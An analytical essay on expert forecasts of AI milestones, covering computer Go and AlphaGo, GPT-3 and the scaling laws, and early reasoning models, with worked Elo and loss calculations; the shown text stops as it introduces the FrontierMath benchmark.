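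Hsu deserves some credit for correctly predicting that somebody would soon apply much more computing power to Go than anyone had before, which turned out to matter. But he was wrong about what was missing, since AlphaGo succeeded by searching far less than Deep Blue. Hsu begins his article by warning against such forecasts. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would surpass people at chess within ten years, but it took forty.

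Yamashita's forecast came closest of those that named a particular year. He was a frontier researcher, but he got his date by extending a trend rather than by judging how hard the remaining problems were. Brundage pointed out that the trend then slowed, at least as measured by the best rank a program had achieved on KGS, and that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in 2015.

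A forecast based on the handicap matches depends heavily on the years you choose. A straight line through the seven stones of 2010 and the four stones of 2012 reaches zero around the end of 2014. A line from 2010 to September 2015, when the strongest programs were still taking at least four stones, reaches zero in about 2022, nearly as late as Coulom's guess. The data were also poor. Computer-go.info warns that its graph mixes different rating systems and includes programs running on anything from two-core laptops to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips (GPUs). AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats a warning from the Go programmer David Fotland that the older ratings are unreliable because programs seldom played in human tournaments.

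### David Levy's two records

Levy is the most useful forecaster in the table because he had also forecast chess, in public and with money at stake. In 1968 he bet £500, more than half a year's salary, that no computer would beat him in a chess match within ten years. He won that bet against two well-known AI researchers, John McCarthy and Donald Michie, and then won a second one covering another five years. Later, in an article called "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?", he correctly predicted that 1997 would be the first year in which a program won a match against a reigning world champion.

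He also made one correct forecast about Go, that no program would win a match against a professional by 1994. After that, he often predicted that programs would not beat professionals until about 2035.

Levy's reason was partly the number of moves, but mainly the nature of Go expertise. Strong players often can't say why one move is best. They may say that a position has "better shape", which other strong players understand but nobody can turn into a rule for a program. Levy asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they couldn't get this knowledge from the experts.

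The question is based on the assumption that a program must get its knowledge from an expert's explanation. Explaining expert moves was a real obstacle to building programs that way, but AlphaGo's policy network was trained on the moves themselves, so nobody had to explain them. The value network relied less directly on experts, since it was trained on games the program had played against itself.

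Levy could have noticed this earlier. His argument implied that programs shouldn't improve quickly with hardly any expert knowledge, but Monte Carlo programs had been doing so since 2006, and by 2013 one had beaten a 9-dan professional with a four-stone head start. He still kept the same predicted date, at least until AlphaGo.

Levy forecast chess well, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at 1997. The title of his article suggests that he was thinking about brute force. Hsu reports that a chess program gained 200 to 300 rating points for every extra move it could look ahead, so anyone who expected faster computers could estimate when programs would reach the top. For Go, Levy had no comparable trend, only an argument about an obstacle. He may have forecast well when he had a trend and badly when he judged difficulty, but the evidence covers only one person and two games.

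Levy himself gave a different explanation, writing that he had failed to allow for Demis Hassabis, a brilliant games player, deciding to take up computer Go. On this account, he misjudged who would work on the problem and with what resources.

### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. It expected some 33 winners of its Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to attend. In one discussion somebody asked Ken Thompson, the inventor of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, when computers would beat people at Go.

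Thompson answered by recalling a world computer chess championship around 1980, where the participants had all guessed when a program would beat the human champion and everyone except him had been far too optimistic. The moderator then polled the audience about Go, coming down from 90 years in steps of ten. When he reached "less than ten years", one man put up his hand and people laughed. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui a little over three years later.

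The poll is hard to score, although it looks like a serious failure by distinguished computer scientists. "Fifty years" could have meant "in about fifty years" or "at some point within fifty years", and people who meant the second were right. Quite a few people raised their hands at ten years. Some of them may have meant "within ten years" and taken "less than ten" to mean much sooner. A large part of the audience never voted. The moderator also started with the longest times, which may have drawn people toward late dates, and everyone could see how the famous people around them voted.

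Thompson's warning probably also pushed the answers later. He had been right that the others were too optimistic about chess, but his own guess was 2011, fourteen years after Deep Blue won. His story was therefore evidence that experts' predictions can be too late as well as too early, but the audience took it only as a warning against optimism.

The man who gave the best answer had a weak argument for it. He cited progress in analysing facial expressions and said that Go was a human problem as well as a logical one. Most of the celebrities in the room had made their names in fields such as cryptography and networking, so the poll mainly reflects the views of eminent outsiders rather than people who wrote Go programs.

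### What specialists knew by the end of 2014

The 2012 reinforcement-learning textbook is a better example of expert judgement. Its closing chapter said that learning methods could hardly be used well for Go because the value of a position was very difficult to represent accurately and to learn. It called for new methods that could learn such values and still run quickly, which is a fair description of AlphaGo's value network, but it gave no indication that such a method would arrive within four years.

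The other half of the approach AlphaGo would later use became public in December 2014, when Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, at Edinburgh, reported training an eight-layer neural network to imitate professional players. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 86 percent of games without searching ahead. The page also lists a magazine headline from that month saying that neural networks looked set "to Thrash the Best Human Go Players".

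A few days later a DeepMind researcher announced a stronger network to a mailing list of Go programmers. The twelve-layer network beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games and predicted the expert's move 55 percent of the time. In the discussion (Huang 2014, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*), Yamashita called the results incredible, and another programmer, Erik van der Werf, found them so impressive that they seemed a bit suspicious. Hugh Perkins estimated that anybody could train the Edinburgh network on rented computers for about $125, and DeepMind's for about $2,000.

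The 55 percent figure also makes AlphaGo's improvement to 57 percent look less sudden. Silver and Hassabis gave the previous record as 44 percent, presumably because they counted DeepMind's 2014 network as part of the same project. Anyone on the mailing list could have known about most of the gain from 44 to 57 percent thirteen months before the announcement.

The programmers didn't have the value network. One of them, Stefan Kaitschick, remarked that it was still much easier to suggest a good move than to evaluate a position. Detlef Schmicker explained that training an evaluator was harder because records of expert games show which move the expert chose, but there was no comparable collection of positions with reliable scores. DeepMind generated 30 million games of self-play and used their results instead. Schmicker tried training a network on game outcomes in February 2015, so at least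 one programmer outside DeepMind was pursuing the same idea.

Others were slower to change their minds. Early in 2015 Ingo Althöfer, a mathematics professor and vice-president of the International Computer Games Association, had advised a colleague not to make neural networks a central topic of a research proposal. After AlphaGo he wrote to the list that this was the worst failure of intuition in his mathematical life. Schmicker replied that a friend with a 1990s doctorate in neural networks had once told him they would probably not generalize well in Go. Schmicker thought this intuition had become misleading because the new networks were much larger. The friend's answer is a good example of felt difficulty, because he was judging the problem by the networks he had worked with.

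DeepMind also withheld some information. When Müller asked for game records in 2014, Silver replied that he had permission to release only what was in the paper. Müller had noticed that the paper mentioned a strong Go program, and the programmers knew that Silver and Huang had both worked on Go for years. They had a good idea that a serious attempt was under way, but couldn't tell how much progress it had made.

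### How sudden was AlphaGo?

When Huang (2016) told the same list about the win over Fan Hui, in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the computer scientist Simon Lucas could think of no other mature and strongly contested AI challenge in which a new system had improved so much on its rivals. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". In CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, two French specialists, Marie-Liesse Cauwet and Olivier Teytaud, gave much the same ten-year figure as DeepMind.

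Brundage thought people were overstating this, mainly because of hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 GPUs, whereas he could find no rival program that used more than about 36 CPUs. The smallest version in DeepMind's paper, which ran on 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen.

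The size of the hardware effect is easiest to see in *Elo ratings*, which turn differences in strength into expected results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points. Brundage reported that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from about 2,200 points to well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. An 800-point gap means about 99 wins in 100 games. If DeepMind had run the same program on one small machine, few people would have called it a breakthrough.

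Brundage also considered the size of DeepMind's team, 15 to 20 people, and noted that rival programs were already improving with neural networks. Facebook's program had risen two or three dan within months, to 5 dan, and the new version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. He saw little effort to model a trend that accounted for these factors.

I find Brundage's point about hardware convincing as far as it goes, but it understates how much the method contributed.

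Earlier programs couldn't make good use of so much computing power. Petr Baudis, another programmer on the list, first attributed much of the success to Google's resources. He then added that anyone who had tried to run tree search on a cluster knew how hard it was to benefit from extra hardware. He thought DeepMind's achievement was a method that kept improving as it was given more. The small version of AlphaGo also benefited from large hardware, because it used networks that DeepMind had trained on 50 GPUs over several weeks.

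A list member named Darren calculated from DeepMind's paper how much each part of AlphaGo added to its strength on a single machine. Adding the value network to the other parts gained 474 Elo points, enough to win about 94 games in 100 against the version without it. Adding the policy network gained 813. With any two of its three main parts (the policy network, the value network and the simulated games), AlphaGo already beat Crazy Stone and Zen.

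Both sides can therefore be right, because AlphaGo was a large jump over any program people could have played against in 2015, and a smaller one over what a big team with the same computers might have built from published ideas. Brundage reports that game specialists had discussed this possibility about a year earlier, and generally agreed that Google or another company could speed up progress with a concerted effort. A forecast of "ten years, unless a large company tries" would have been much better than "ten years". Coulom may have meant something like it, but people quote the short version.

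### Forecasting the Lee Sedol match

The announcement in January 2016 set up a second test of expectations. Everyone could now learn how AlphaGo worked and study its games before the match against Lee Sedol six weeks later.

Many specialists still backed Lee. Schaeffer told *Nature*, in an article reprinted as Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, that he would put his money on Lee, though he thought the program might win within a year or two. He was reasoning from chess, where computers beat Kasparov eight years after they began regularly beating grandmasters. Baudis also bet on Lee. He thought AlphaGo had inherited tree search's weakness in long, complicated fights, and that Lee, who was famous for fighting, would find it. Their doubts were reasonable, since Fan Hui ranked only around 600th or 700th in the world.

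Huang answered Baudis by pointing to a fight that AlphaGo had handled well, then said he wasn't allowed to reveal how strong the program had become. Hassabis, who could see the current program's results against the October version, said he was quietly confident. Cauwet and Teytaud correctly inferred that DeepMind's optimism might well be reliable, because only DeepMind could test the program before the match. Brundage also gave weight to Hassabis's confidence, and extrapolated DeepMind's curve of playing strength against hardware to show that more thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo to Lee's level.

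The people who got this forecast right either had the private results or took the confidence of those who did as evidence. Schaeffer and Baudis knew a great deal about game programs, but only about earlier ones.

### The four readings applied to Go

Researchers' forecasts for computer Go included some large misses and a few good predictions. How bad the misses were depends on what the forecasters meant. If Coulom's "maybe ten years" was an average wait with a steady 10 percent chance each year, he was allowing a 19 percent chance of a win within two years (1 − 0.9²), so a win that soon wouldn't be much of a surprise. Levy's forecast of 2035 is harder to defend. By early 2015 it implied a wait of twenty years, or about a 5 percent chance of a win in the following year on the same assumption, and he had ignored nearly a decade of contrary evidence.

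The evidence that researchers are biased toward late dates is weaker than it seems. Levy, Coulom and the forum player all predicted dates that were too late, but Yamashita's was slightly early, and Hsu and Bowling gave time limits that proved correct. We also have only the forecasts that somebody happened to preserve, often because AlphaGo had made them interesting. Bowling's answer was published only after the Fan Hui match, when Brundage wanted examples of experts who weren't surprised. In chess, the closest comparison, Simon's forecast was thirty years too early and Thompson's was fourteen years too late.

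Outsiders as a group did no better than researchers. The forum player predicted ten years, as Coulom did, but about three years earlier, and the celebrities of 2012 seem to have done worse than either. Trend extrapolation did better than judgement, but a Go programmer did the extrapolation, and carefully repeating it in 2015 might have given a date in the 2020s.

The claim that "far off" carries no information gets the most support here. People said "ten years" in 2011 and in 2014, and Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, said Go players had still felt it was "another 10 years or so" away when AlphaGo won. The forecast stayed the same while the true distance shrank from five years to nothing. Other signals did change. People on the mailing list were excited in December 2014 in a way they hadn't been before, and Bowling gave his five-year limit within a few months of the neural-network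 papers. Somebody who had asked Go programmers what had surprised them lately, instead of how many years were left, would have had about ten months' warning before the Fan Hui match.

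## GPT-3 and the researchers who expected scaling to work

After AlphaGo, the next big surprise in AI came from language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. The best-known example is GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. As with AlphaGo, most accounts of who expected it were written afterwards. But one researcher had already made a public forecast about language programs, with a number and a deadline.

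### A forecast about pronouns

Yudkowsky asked a conference panel what nobody would be able to do within two years. One panellist named Winograd schemas and was "quite confident" that no program would score 80 or 90 percent on them by then. The best recent result was between 50 and 60 percent.

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" is the trophy. If you replace "big" with "small", "it" is the suitcase. People find this easy because they know how containers work. Hector Levesque proposed the puzzles in 2011 (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2022). Solving them seemed to require common sense. Each has two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

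According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance on the original puzzles scored 57.1 percent in 2018. OpenAI's GPT-2 reached about 71 percent in February 2019. In mid-2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues *fine-tuned* a general language model called RoBERTa, which means they gave it extra training on one kind of task, in this case a large new set of similar puzzles. It then solved 90.1 percent of the originals.

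Whether the forecast held depends on when the panel met, which Yudkowsky doesn't say. His essay came out in October 2017. If the panel met at the start of that year, the panellist was right, because the best score was still about nine points short of 80 when the two years ended. The score passed 80 about six months later. If the panel met just before the essay appeared, the forecast failed with two or three months to go. Either way, a prediction that a leading researcher had picked as safe held for about two years. The method that took the score past 80 was also new, since the first language models of RoBERTa's type date from 2018.

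The panellist may still have been right that programs lacked common sense. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, are prominent critics of the idea that these systems understand language. In *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), they and three co-authors concluded that the winning systems could work out what pronouns referred to in short passages but hadn't shown common sense, and couldn't reliably answer simple questions about a story. If the programs did lack common sense, the panellist was wrong to assume that they would need it to get a high score, a mistake Yudkowsky had already described in the case of chess.

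### What GPT-3 could do

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It has nearly the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. The largest comparable model before GPT-3, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) across about 300 billion tokens of text. Improving a model by using more computation, data and parameters, with little change of method, is called *scaling*.

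GPT-3 was surprising because it could learn a new task from a few solved examples, without any change to its parameters. Researchers normally fine-tuned a model on thousands of examples of each task. Brown and colleagues instead put between 10 and 100 solved examples into the prompt, the text the model has to continue, followed by one unsolved example.

GPT-3 correctly answered 71.2 percent of the questions in the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, slightly more than the best fine-tuned system, even though that system could look things up. It scored between 88 and 90 percent on the Winograd schemas without any fine-tuning. Some of the schemas had appeared in its training text, but the effect seemed small. It did poorly on other tasks. When it had to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4 percent, no better than chance. On a reading test that required working with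 numbers, it scored 36.5, compared with 89.1 for the best fine-tuned system.

### Predicting the loss

Four months earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had published a way to forecast how well a larger model would predict text. They measured this by the *loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 10 would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

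They trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, whether they increased the parameters, the data or the computation. For computation, if you choose the other two well, the law is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α, with C₀ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ and α ≈ 0.050

where *C* is the computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second gets through in a day. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, so anyone could have calculated in January 2020 that

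L ≈ (3.1 × 10⁸ / 3,640)^0.050 ≈ 85,000^0.050 ≈ 1.76

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern, the essayist quoted earlier, used the curve that Brown's team had fitted to its results to calculate an actual loss of about 1.73. The predicted and actual figures aren't strictly comparable, because the studies measured loss on different text. But agreement to within about 2 percent is impressive for a model more than a hundred times larger than any that Kaplan's team had tested. Brown and colleagues also reported that the trend had continued over another hundredfold increase in computation with only slight deviations.

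By the same formula, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which would lower GPT-3's loss from 1.76 to about 1.57. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but he seems to have used base-2 logarithms for GPT-2 and natural logarithms for GPT-3. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the real drop was about a quarter.

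The forecast could easily have failed. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the law held, and warned that this made it hard to know when to trust it. They also found that two of their laws contradicted each other at large scales, so the trend had to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of training compute. They thought that figure might be ten times too high or too low, so they couldn't rule out a breakdown at the scale of GPT-3, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train.

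In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind kept the power law but fitted different coefficients, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes. The two teams had also counted model size differently, since Kaplan's left out the layers that store the vocabulary (see *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024)). By the new figures, companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Kaplan's team was right about the trend but partly wrong about how to divide a training budget between model size and text.

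### The people who expected scaling to stop

In 2020, critics of GPT-3 made claims about what it could do and about what a larger model would do. The two are easy to confuse, but even entirely correct claims about GPT-3 can be a bad guide to what a larger model would do.

Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, a group led by Yonatan Bisk argued that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward". They pointed to LAMBADA, a benchmark where a program has to guess the last word of a passage, which usually requires reading the whole passage. Going from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 17 billion had raised the best score by only 1.5 points.

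Brown and colleagues quoted this and disagreed. If each doubling in size had still added 1.5 points, GPT-3, which is about 3.4 doublings larger than the 17-billion model, would have gained about 5 points. It gained 8 without examples in the prompt and 18 with them. Some of the larger gain had little to do with size. The examples showed that the answer had to be exactly one word, and in that format even a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 beat the 17-billion model. So Bisk's group had underestimated how much scaling would help, and probably also how much existing models could do with better prompts. The group also thought that learning language takes experience of the world beyond text, which a LAMBADA score can't refute.

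Marcus and Davis mostly made claims of the first kind. In August 2020 they published examples in MIT Technology Review of GPT-3 failing at everyday reasoning. In one, somebody added a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person's death. These failures are good evidence that GPT-3 didn't reliably understand ordinary situations.

A model's failures are weak evidence about the next model, though, because you can't tell which ones more scale will fix. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of different sizes and tested them on arithmetic. The largest was reliable at adding and subtracting two-digit numbers and usually right with three digits, but the second largest, with 13 billion parameters, did much worse. A critic who tested only the 13-billion-parameter model could have published an accurate list of its arithmetic mistakes,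 and many of them would have disappeared at the next size up, but its failures at comparing word meanings would have stayed.

In October 2020 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, compared building intelligent machines by enlarging language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the moon. Such planes might break altitude records, he argued, but reaching the moon requires a different approach. His claim is hard to check, because he and an enthusiast for scaling could expect the same benchmark results for years. They disagree about whether scaling can eventually produce intelligent machines, and LeCun gave no date or test that would show who was right.

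François Chollet, a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that a system can become skilled at almost any task with enough training data, so skill acquired this way is poor evidence of intelligence. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that would be hard to prepare for because each had its own rule. This was close to a forecast that scaling alone wouldn't solve ARC. Language models made little progress on it until *reasoning models* arrived, as the next section describes.

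Gwern also belongs on this list, though he is usually counted among those who believed in scaling. He had expected GPT-3 to have closer to 100 billion parameters, and he thought recent models suggested that the gains from scaling were already shrinking, which might make it hard to justify scaling further.

### The people who expected it to continue

The best early evidence of foresight is a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, published two and a half years before GPT-3. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured how errors fell with more data in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They found power laws in all four and stressed the importance of continuing to increase computation. They didn't predict a system like GPT-3, but they described the regularity it would depend on.

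Kaplan's paper from January 2020 is more specific. His group wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". This wasn't an independent forecast, because all ten of them also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper four months later. They were predicting what would happen if somebody paid to train larger models, and they worked for a company that was about to do so. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million, and spending that much on one model is fairly good evidence that the company expected scaling to work.

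Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in the summer of 2019, as Gwern quotes him, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." He stated the idea clearly but gave no numbers. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said of the company's program for playing the video game Dota that "we kept waiting to hit a wall". Even people at the company that bet on scaling apparently expected it to stop working at some point.

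Dario Amodei, who guided Kaplan's project and now runs the AI company Anthropic, has the strongest claim to have foreseen that scaling would work, but the weakest evidence for it. In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he recalled an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It said that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic things, such as the amount of computation, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and a goal that you can keep training toward.

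He dated this document to 2017, but he also said that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote it, and GPT-1 came out in June 2018. He may have meant that it already existed inside OpenAI, since he says elsewhere in the interview that his colleague Alec Radford was working on it in 2017. He may also have the year wrong. If he wrote the document before GPT-1 worked, it was a bold guess about several fields of AI, but if he wrote it afterwards, he already had one success to generalize from. Without a dated copy to settle this, a recollection from about eight years later, by somebody whose company depends on scaling, shouldn't count for as much as the Baidu paper.

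He also said in the interview that when he first saw scaling work in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that it would continue as he hoped. Others in the field thought this was much less likely.

All of these people except Gwern were frontier researchers, so GPT-3 is a poor example of researchers being unable to foresee a breakthrough. The successful ones extrapolated a trend rather than judging by how hard language felt with the tools of 2019, and they had the data and machines to test it.

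Yudkowsky's argument about peak knowledge also works less well here than it did for AlphaGo, because the scaling laws had been public since January 2020 and most of the field was still surprised by GPT-3 in May. Outsiders lacked a reason to believe that a curve fitted to small models would hold for a model a hundred times larger, and Kaplan's caveats gave them some reasons to doubt it.

### What the curve couldn't tell them

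The scaling laws predict a language model's loss, but people want to know whether the model can translate, add or write programs, and the researchers who got the loss right couldn't predict that. Kaplan and colleagues warned about this before GPT-3. They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth for decades without showing which technologies will be invented. Smooth improvements in loss, they wrote, might also hide what look like completely new abilities.

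Gwern explains why with an example. Suppose a model has to choose between "he" and "she" in a sentence of roughly 70 characters about Janelle eating ice cream. A model that has no idea about gender and one that understands it perfectly will differ on that single word. Averaged over the sentence, the difference is less than 0.02 bits per character, which nobody would notice on a graph of the loss. Rarer abilities, such as keeping track of who is alive in a story, affect the average even less.

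Nobody could have predicted GPT-3's results on the following three kinds of test from the loss curve. Kaplan's formula for model size predicts that the loss falls smoothly by about 18 percent between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (13.5^−0.076 ≈ 0.82), but the arithmetic scores jumped. On a hard test of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller model scored about 33 percent, the same as guessing among three options, while the largest scored clearly higher in one round of the test. On the word-meaning test, even the largest model did no better than guessing.

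Ganguli and colleagues (2022) made this combination the main subject of *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They pointed out that predictable loss encourages companies to build larger models, because they can be fairly sure of getting something better for their money, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen when people use the models. Gwern asked himself whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of." He also didn't know what a model with 30 percent less loss than GPT-3 would be able to do, and he didn't know anybody who did.

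Believing in scaling didn't help much with predicting its effects on the world, either. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern listed many predictions in 2022 for the following two years, and in 2025 he added notes on how they had turned out. He was right that companies would stop adding parameters and that generating video and audio would mostly take effort and computation. But he had also predicted that the large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. Within months OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its competitors rushed to follow. He calls this his most important mistake, and thinks nobody, inside or outside OpenAI, had realized how popular a somewhat improved model with a convenient web page would be.

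### Why so many people dismissed scaling

According to Gwern, the GPT-3 paper met with "much scoffing", and the usual view was that OpenAI had wasted a lot of computation on moderate gains in benchmark scores. He explains this reaction mostly by the researchers' motives. A lot of research assumed that intelligent behaviour requires complicated designs and clever algorithms, and that work would lose much of its value if a simple network could produce the same behaviour just by being made very large. Few university researchers could afford to train networks that large. He also thinks the experts wanted above all to stay respectable, and would have made the same public statements whether or not scaling was going to work.

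The threat to people's work was real. Gwern had been interested in programs that search automatically for better network designs, but in 2022 he decided that all that work had been a waste compared with just enlarging a standard model. He says whole areas of language research had more or less died. He also reports that some researchers were complaining by then that scaling was "just engineering" and was driving creativity out of the field, which probably means they had lost something.

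But the motive doesn't explain enough. Gwern had no research career to protect, and he still expected the gains to tail off. The people who built GPT-3 were skilled machine-learning researchers, and scaling devalued their training as much as anybody's. By Gwern's own account, Google Brain and DeepMind were the laboratories best able to do what OpenAI did, since they had the machines, money and staff. He says Google Brain was too focused on practical products, while DeepMind believed it had to find the right algorithms one at a time, as if copying the parts of a brain, before scaling each one up. DeepMind's view may have been wrong about language, but it was a theory about how intelligence works, and it had recently led to AlphaGo.

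Gwern judged the field by what people wrote on Twitter and how they reacted to OpenAI's announcements, which is also the wrong kind of evidence about the sceptics, because people who dislike something tend to write about it more than people who have no opinion. To test his explanation, you'd have to ask a sample of researchers, preferably anonymously, and see whether those whose work scaling would replace were more sceptical than others who knew just as much, and whether they became less sceptical when the evidence came in. Some institutions did become less sceptical. In late October 2020, five months after GPT-3, Gwern could find no other comparable model with even 17 billion parameters. By mid-2022 several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, and DeepMind and Google Brain were both making scaling a priority, though he still described belief in scaling as a minority view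 among researchers.

Gwern's complaint that experts avoid saying anything testable fits LeCun's analogy quite well, but not the panellist who named a score and a deadline for Winograd schemas, or Bisk's group, who gave a measurement as their reason. Gwern lists a handful of "diehard" believers in neural networks who saw it coming, including Sutskever, Amodei and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1998 that computers powerful enough to rival people would become affordable in the 2020s. They deserve credit, but other approaches to AI had stubborn believers too, and we hear less about them because their approaches didn't work. In 2015 an outsider would have had to decide which of these minorities to trust, and it isn't clear how.

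### How the scaling view has done since

The narrow version of the scaling view, that larger language models trained on more text would keep getting better at predicting it, has held up well since 2020. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that this kind of training was still giving gains, and that his company saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning, which laboratories now add as a second stage. Patel pointed out that there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore can't check Amodei's claim about it as they could check Kaplan's formula against GPT-3.

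Researchers have also become more careful about what the laws are. *Scaling laws* in current textbooks usually include a floor,

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^−α

where *L*∞ is the loss that no amount of computation will remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local description of the range where somebody has measured it, because experiments in different ranges give different slopes. Since α is small, large increases in computation still buy only modest reductions in loss.

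The broad claim that scaling is most of what it takes to reach human-level intelligence is still disputed. Patel put to Amodei an objection based on the views of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" is a standard argument for relying on computation. According to the objection, a system that learned as people do wouldn't need companies to build special training exercises to teach it to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. Amodei agreed that there is a real puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any person sees, but he guessed that it probably doesn't matter. He compared training to something between human evolution and human learning.

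Amodei told Patel that he still holds the hypothesis he wrote down at OpenAI and has seen very little that conflicts with it. His list of what matters has seven items, including data quality and the choice of training goal, so he could blame a disappointing model on any of them without giving up the hypothesis. Kaplan's group took a bigger risk in January 2020 by publishing a formula that GPT-3's results could have contradicted four months later.

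## Reasoning models: what mathematicians, benchmark designers and the builders expected

A *reasoning model* works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering a question, whereas GPT-3 starts answering at once. Companies train reasoning models to do this mainly with reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind used to improve AlphaGo's policy network. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Two years later, reasoning models answered nearly every question on two benchmarks where the best systems had at first failed almost all of them. Mathematicians, benchmark designers and the models' builders had all commented beforehand on how long this would take.

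### Why thinking for longer helps

By 2022 researchers knew that a language model does better on hard questions when prompted to write out its steps. They could also ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. In an example from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026), this kind of voting raised the score of Google's model Minerva on a mathematics benchmark from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts. Voting can't help when the model's most common answer is wrong.

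Reinforcement learning improves the attempts themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by having it write 16 solutions to each question. A program gave each solution a reward *r* of 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Training then made each solution more or less likely according to its *advantage*,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward of the 16 solutions and σ is their standard deviation. If four solutions are right, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Nobody shows the model how to reason. It just becomes more likely to write the kind of solution that worked. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training as they grew more accurate, presumably because solutions that took small steps and checked them came out right more often.

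If all 16 solutions are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a question one time in a hundred has about a 15 percent chance of at least one success in 16 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁶). For a model that solves it one time in 100,000, the chance is about 0.016 percent. The same procedure can therefore fail completely on a weak model and work well on a better one. Noam Brown, who helped to build o1 at OpenAI, makes a similar point in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from 2025. In his view, GPT-2 would have gained almost nothing from extra thinking, just as a pigeon would play chess no better after thinking about it for a thousand years. Anyone who had tried the method on GPT-2 would have seen it fail without learning how much better the model had to be.

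Thinking for longer also helps a trained model, because it can try an approach, find that it fails and try another. It helps much less with facts that the model either learned in training or didn't, such as somebody's date of birth. Brown had found that letting a program think before it moved in poker or the board game Diplomacy helped as much as making it 1,000 to 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. The index's best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

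### How long FrontierMath would last

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model has to give a final answer that a computer can check, and a random guess has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. The best models solved about 2 percent of the problems.

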